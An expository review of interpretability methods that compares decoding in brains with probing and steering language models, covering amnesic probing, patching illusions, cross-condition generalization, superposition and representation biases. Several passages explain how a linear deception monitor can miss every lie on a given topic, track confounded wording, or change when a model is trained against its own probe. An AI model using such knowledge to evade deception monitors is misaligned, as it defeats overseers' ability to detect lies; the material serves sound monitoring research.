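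The fitted networks only predict how a mouse would respond, because the researchers trained them on activity from unperturbed animals, and other networks might fit the same data. But Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues cite stimulation experiments with similar results. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited to enhance perception* also found that, in a whisker task, the number of neurons the researchers activated predicted the bias in perception, while the neurons' tuning did not. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, however, pushing a trained network's activity along a decoded direction did bias its choices. Decoding accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a decoded direction controls behavior, which depends on the circuit.

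### Removing a property from a language model

Researchers can also remove decodable information from a language model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers to read a grammatical property from BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. They removed the directions the classifiers used, trained new classifiers on what was left, and repeated this until a classifier could do little better than guess the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

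Without any removal, word prediction was 94% accurate. The results were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
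| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could identify the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing the more common label, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it much more than removing random directions did. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important too, but this is less clear because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

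They also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance. With only six properties, the test could detect only a very strong correlation, and probe accuracies aren't directly comparable when some labels are easier to guess than others. The phrase results are better evidence, but they depend on the task, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

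### Directions that read well and directions that steer well

Researchers often steer a model with a probe's weights. This assumes that the best direction for reading a variable is also a good one for changing it, but noise can make these directions differ. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the best decoder for context had weights proportional to (1, −0.5), although the contexts differed only along the first axis. Adding these weights to the activity would shift context but also shift reward half as far in the negative direction. Adding the difference between the average activity in the two contexts would change only context.

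Marks and Tegmark, among others, had already found that the mean difference can steer better than a trained probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the whole range between the two, using directions proportional to

$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for noise, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. To compare directions fairly, they chose the strength of each push so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

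In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference, and they differed from the best probing directions in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

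This helps explain why, in the secret-bit game, the direction that decoded the truth more accurately had less effect on the answers. It also means that failing to steer a model with a probe's weights is weak evidence that the model does not use the variable. Researchers should at least try steering with the mean difference too.

Some variables may resist steering along any single direction. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on puzzles in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers tried steering with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimized to make correct answers more likely, but none helped consistently. In one set of tests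 on 256 problems, the best interventions corrected five wrong answers and made three or four correct ones wrong.

This doesn't show that the model ignores the information about correctness. The next move differs from puzzle to puzzle, so adding the same vector every time can't specify which two numbers to combine. The model could still use the information to decide when to backtrack.

### Patches that create their own effect

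Another common intervention is activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace some of its activity with values from another input. Sometimes they replace only the part along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can change the answer to match the other input even when the direction does not carry the relevant variable.

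Suppose the activity has two coordinates. The first differs between the inputs, but nothing downstream reads it. The second affects the output but is normally the same for both inputs, so it is dormant. Let the activity be (4, 0) for input A and (0, 0) for input B. Replacing B's whole activity with A's has no effect on the output, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Now patch only along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The inputs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds

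$$\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(2,2)$$

The second coordinate is now 2, a value it has for neither input, and the output changes. The patch has activated a dormant pathway through a difference that does not otherwise affect the model's output.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a model that had to decide which of two people in a sentence receives something. In one layer, a learned direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, and they consider patches there less prone to the illusion.

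Other researchers dispute the interpretation of the dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends always measuring the effect of patching the whole state as well, which is useful whether or not the interpretation is right. For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of +2 and the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, has an effect of −2, which add up to the whole state's effect of zero. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

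We can also work out how large the excess can get. Let θ be the angle between the change in activity from one input to the other and the direction that affects the output most. If θ is below 90 degrees, the most effective single direction has

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole state. This is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and 3 times at about 78 degrees. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect will tend to find these inflated cases. On one benchmark, a widely used method of this kind typically had two to three times the effect of patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match a target effect instead of maximizing it, most of the excess disappeared.

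### Questions that exact interventions leave open

Interventions are much easier in a network than in a brain. A researcher can run the same text twice with a single change, set any activation to any value, and repeat the test on thousands of examples. The striatum experiment needed light-sensitive neurons, an implanted lens and a custom-built system to activate a handful of cells. Training a network with a geometric loss is less selective than patching it, because training alters the weights and can teach the model other things.

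Even an exact intervention can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, like (2, 2) in the example. The network's response then shows what it can do, but not necessarily what it normally does. It helps to match different pushes by their side effects on unrelated text, but Sadeghi and Becker point out that matched pushes may still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

Removing a direction can also miss a variable that the network does use, because other directions may carry the same information. Elazar and colleagues needed 11 rounds of removal before their classifiers could no longer predict whether a word ended a phrase. Later layers may compensate for the removal. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence of backup components that are normally inactive but switch on when researchers disable another component. Intervening just before the output leaves no later layers to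 compensate, but it can't show whether the network used the variable earlier.

A cross-condition design could make interventions more informative. In the button task, where context reverses every correct response, researchers could estimate the context direction in a network from two images with opposite responses. They could then swap the activity along this direction while the network responds to the other two images. If the network uses the direction to represent context, "hold" should become "release" for one image and "release" should become "hold" for the other. A direction that only pushes the network toward one response could not produce both changes.

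## What differs between recording a brain and reading a network

Researchers can swap the context direction in the button task because they know every condition and can change one variable at a time. Ordinary text has no such list of conditions. Language models also differ from brains in how noisy their activity is, how much of it researchers can see, and how they store information. These differences affect what a cross-condition test can show.

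### No closed list of conditions

In the button task, CCGP is an average over every way of leaving out one condition from each side. Texts differ in topic, language, length, tone, speaker and countless other properties, so they have no complete set of splits to average over, and a probe's average score depends on which splits the researcher thought of.

Even a short list of properties soon becomes too long to test in full. If each property has two values, each new one doubles the number of conditions:

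| Two-valued properties | Conditions | Balanced dichotomies | Decoders, leaving out one condition per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 35 | 560 |
| 4 | 16 | 6,435 | 411,840 |
| 5 | 32 | 300,540,195 | About 77 billion |

Most of these dichotomies are uninteresting. If a tester keeps only the five named properties, 1,280 decoders are enough. The number of texts is then the limit, because at 20 texts per condition, five properties require 640 texts and ten require 20,480.

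In practice, a tester can cross the few variables that a probe is most likely to confuse and let everything else vary at random, independently of the label. For a truth probe, these could be whether a statement is true, whether the model was told to make it, and whether it contains a negation. Crossing them gives eight conditions again, and CCGP for truth is well defined. Zeng and Wang crossed context, response and reward in the same way. In 400 texts, the correlation between the label and a randomly assigned property has a standard deviation of only 0.05, which leaves a probe little to exploit.

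*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a design of this kind for short scenarios. The researchers varied the phrasing and the characters' identities, avoided words that name the property being probed, and left whole types of scenario out of training. As with cross-classification in brain imaging, a good score doesn't show that the probe would still work if a property shared by every text, such as the language, were changed.

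### New to the decoder or new to the system

CCGP simulates novelty by leaving some conditions out of the decoder's training data. As Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge, their monkeys had experienced all of these conditions repeatedly. That experience may be why the decoder works, because learning that a condition belongs to context 1 may have moved the neural activity for that condition to the correct side of the decoder's boundary.

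In a condition that is new to the animal as well as to the decoder, the activity could lie in a different part of activity space. In the worked example with g = 0.5, a context decoder trained on rewarded trials had an accuracy of 0.91 on unrewarded ones. Its weights are proportional to (1, 0, 0.5), and on unrewarded trials the third coordinate averages −0.5 in context 1 and 0.5 in context 2. Suppose these averages are −2 and 2 in an unfamiliar kind of trial, because no learning has brought them closer together. The decoder's average score is then zero in both contexts, so it performs at chance.

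Bernardi and colleagues describe an experiment that would test a monkey on combinations it had never seen. A monkey that already knows the task would learn a new cue for each context, but would see each cue with only three of that context's four conditions. If the geometry stays the same during this learning, the monkey should link the fourth condition to the correct cue the first time it sees them together. In principle, the CCGP of other groupings would predict which other associations transfer. Checking many of these predictions would be difficult, because the experimenters would have to create many new situations within a session.

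A deployed language model may encounter situations that are new to both the model and the probe, such as an unfamiliar tool or kind of task. Leaving one dataset out of the probe's training doesn't test the probe in such situations if the model was trained on plenty of similar text. Developers often can't tell whether it was, because the model's training data are so large.

Researchers who train a model themselves can measure how the conditions it was trained on affect a probe's generalization. They could fine-tune a model on six of eight conditions, train a probe on the same six and test it on the other two. They would then repeat the probe's training and test on a model fine-tuned on all eight. The difference between the two probes' scores would show how much ordinary CCGP overstates generalization to situations that are new to the model. Developers can also train a network against its own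 probe, which nobody can do with a brain. This may change the activity that the probe relies on.

### Complete access and no trial noise

With an open-weight model, a researcher can save every value in the residual stream for the same text, so there are no errors from pooling neurons recorded in different sessions.

The same text also produces the same activations each time, apart from rounding, even if the model chooses its next word at random. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) points out that a deterministic model's activations therefore can't contain information that is absent from its input. This is a reason to compare every probe with a classifier that reads the text directly.

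This comparison mattered in Sion's own experiment, which tested whether a probe could recover a path that a language model had not chosen in a small symbolic environment. The probe scored 0.020 on 293 test pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. If the probe had scored 0.15, that might have seemed to show that the model represents its alternatives, even though the baseline scored higher without using activations.

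Probes are easy to fit when activations have many dimensions. In N dimensions, a linear decoder can fit any labelling of up to N + 1 points in general position. Sion had 2,625 training examples in 5,376 dimensions, which is below this limit. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear classifier separated small training sets without error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset.

Held-out accuracy is a stricter test. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that, across three models that process images and text, probes with random labels had an average held-out accuracy between 0.478 and 0.486, while probes that separated normal inputs from "blind" ones reached at least 0.99. So high held-out accuracy requires a real difference between the two sets of inputs, but in a space with many dimensions, a tiny difference can be enough.

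Suppose the averages of two sets of texts differ by δ standard deviations in each of N independent dimensions. A decoder that uses the difference between the averages of m training examples from each set has an accuracy on new texts of roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\delta^2}{2\sqrt{\delta^2+2/m}}\right)$$

With δ = 0.1 and m = 100, the accuracy is 0.72 for 400 dimensions, about the size of a pooled recording, and 0.97 for 4,096, a typical width for a language model. With 20 examples per set, it is still 0.83 for 4,096 dimensions. Real activations are correlated, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. Even so, a slight difference in length or formality between the sets can be enough to make a probe accurate. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires two controls, one with random labels and one with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences.

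A null model for a network also needs a substitute for trial noise. Repeating a trial gives slightly different activity in a brain but identical activations in a network, so each condition's cloud of points has to come from varying the text, for example by changing the wording or names. The size of the cloud then depends on how much the tester varies the texts. Texts that closely follow a template produce small clouds, so a probe can seem to generalize better just because the texts are more alike.

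The geometric null model carries over to networks with a random rotation in place of a permutation. Bernardi and colleagues permuted the neurons within each cloud, but rotation is a more natural choice in a residual stream, because the stream's axes have no special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could transform such a space and undo the transformation in the weights that read it, and the model would behave identically.

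Dependence between related texts also affects the chance level. In a follow-up experiment, Sion used pairs of environments with opposite correct answers. Sion first set chance at 25%, the rate at which two independent guesses are both right. But a useless probe that always gave opposite answers within a pair would get both right half the time. Sion discovered this in simulations before collecting the data, then measured accuracy on single environments and kept related ones together in the significance test. Accuracy was 0.521, not significantly above chance (p = 0.18).

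### Layers are not brain areas, and positions are not moments

Two brain areas contain different neurons, so a researcher can't apply a decoder trained on the hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex. The layers of a transformer all add to the same residual stream, so a probe from layer 10 can be applied unchanged at layer 20. A difference between layers shows how the stream changed between them, rather than what separate organs specialize in. Zeng and Wang found that context was easier to read in their models' higher layers and that its directions were more parallel there. This is a much weaker result than the similarity of function implied by their term for those layers, a "hippocampal-like functional band".

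A network's layers are successive transformations of one input, not moments in time. Sion describes recordings by Adam Johnson and David Redish from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze. The decoded position ran ahead of the animal, sometimes along one path and then along the other. If a probe decoded one path at layer 10 and another at layer 20, this would not be the same kind of event. Even if activations are saved before the model outputs its choice, an earlier layer may already have settled it.

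A monkey has to keep a remembered object in some lasting form, because the activity from when it saw the object is gone. A transformer can instead use attention to copy information from any earlier token position. A probe that fails at the last token therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the variable, which may still be readable at the word that introduced it.

### Mixed selectivity is not superposition

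Superposition means a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, features interfere with each other when they occur together, but rare features seldom do.

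High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly orthogonal directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 1/64. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even when the features must be linearly decodable.

Researchers often discuss superposition and mixed selectivity together because single neurons can respond to several things in both. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* treats mixed selectivity as the counterpart of polysemanticity, the machine-learning term for a unit that responds to several features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also equates mixed selectivity with polysemanticity, but says that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Similarity of Neural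 Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites mixed selectivity as a reason to think that brains use superposition, but leaves open whether neural activity has the sparse, linear form that superposition requires.

Mixed selectivity is weak evidence for superposition because it can arise without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that each have their own neuron. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons respond to both features (linear mixed selectivity), but the features' directions are still at right angles and there are no more features than dimensions.

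Nonlinear mixed selectivity differs from superposition even more. It spreads a few variables over extra dimensions, so that three two-valued variables can take up seven dimensions instead of three. This increases the number of classifications a linear decoder can make. Superposition packs many features into few dimensions, which increases the number of features represented. In Elhage and colleagues' model, the activity is a weighted sum of features with no interactions, and most features are absent from any one input. But in the button task, context, reward and action all have a value on every trial. To find superposition in a brain area, researchers would have to show that it encodes more features than it has dimensions, which they can't do with a task that has eight conditions.

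Superposition can make a probe fail in a new setting even if its feature's direction never changes. Shi and colleagues describe two features, each either 0 or 1, that share a single dimension:

$$h=f_1-f_2$$

If each feature is present 5% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU explains about 95% of the variance in either one, while the best linear estimate explains only half. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score doesn't show that a feature is absent. A probe that only classifies does better, because the rule "h is above one half" detects the first feature whenever the second is absent.

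The rule fails when both features are present, because h is then zero. If the second feature accompanies 5% of the positive training examples, the probe misses 5% of them, and it will miss half in a new setting where the feature accompanies half of the positive examples. If the first feature were deception and the second a certain topic, a deception monitor would miss every lie about that topic. Within the topic, h would be 0 for lies and −1 for honest answers, so the probe would still score lies higher and only the threshold would be wrong, as in the parallelogram.

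Some features may not be single directions. In several language models, the average activity for the seven days of the week forms a circle in calendar order. On an evenly spaced circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.90. The parallelism score for "one day later" would be low because the steps aren't parallel, even though the days are arranged regularly, so a low score doesn't show that the activity lacks structure.

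Researchers can also read too much into such a shape. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between two days on the circle represent anything in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activity along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering the activity along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. In ordinary text, the activity clustered around the seven days and left the spaces between them empty. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, and that the circle comes from drawing a curve through their averages.

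Linear methods can sometimes work even when the shapes are nonlinear. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reconstructs such shapes from one-dimensional features, including twelve related to months. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), linear decoders read an object's position on the celestial sphere from the activity of six of seven models, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Such a variable needs a decoder for each coordinate instead of a single yes-or-no probe.

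### Simple features take up more of the activity

A variable's share of the variance in activity may be a poor guide to its role in the computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network on 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. It learned both perfectly on held-out data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe the activity just before the output layer, where a linear readout can recover both answers. The easy feature, the single input's value, explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature.

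This is partly because networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Rarer features also explained less variance, as did features that came later in a transformer's output. But in one experiment, image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than color, although they learned color more easily. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, also led to a slight bias toward the hard feature when used with a common training method.

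A linear decoder can still read a weakly represented feature, but may miss it if the training labels also fit a stronger one. A tenfold difference in variance is about a 3.2-fold difference in distance. In the four-point example, a twofold difference was enough to make a context decoder track reward when the training trials confounded the two. Similarly, a probe trained on examples where deception always coincides with an easier feature, such as the wording of an instruction, would track the wording when the two conflict. Keeping only the directions with the most variance, as Yoo and Skapars did before selecting components, could remove the weaker feature altogether.

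We don't know whether brains have the same bias. To measure it, researchers would have to know everything the animal computes, as they do for a small network. The bias also affects comparisons between systems. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard one. A language model and the hippocampus could appear similar because they share the simplest variables of a task.

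One objection is that "bias" is the wrong word, because the differences in variance reflect real differences in the computation. For example, a smaller push flipped the network's answer for the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection but reply that common analyses still lead researchers to overlook features the system uses. Interventions only partly solve the problem, since researchers usually pick their targets with the same analyses. A strong push along one direction can also hide the effects of another mechanism.

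Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A system can therefore use a variable that no simple decoder can read. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and the researchers suggest that similar constraints may push brains and trained networks toward simpler formats.
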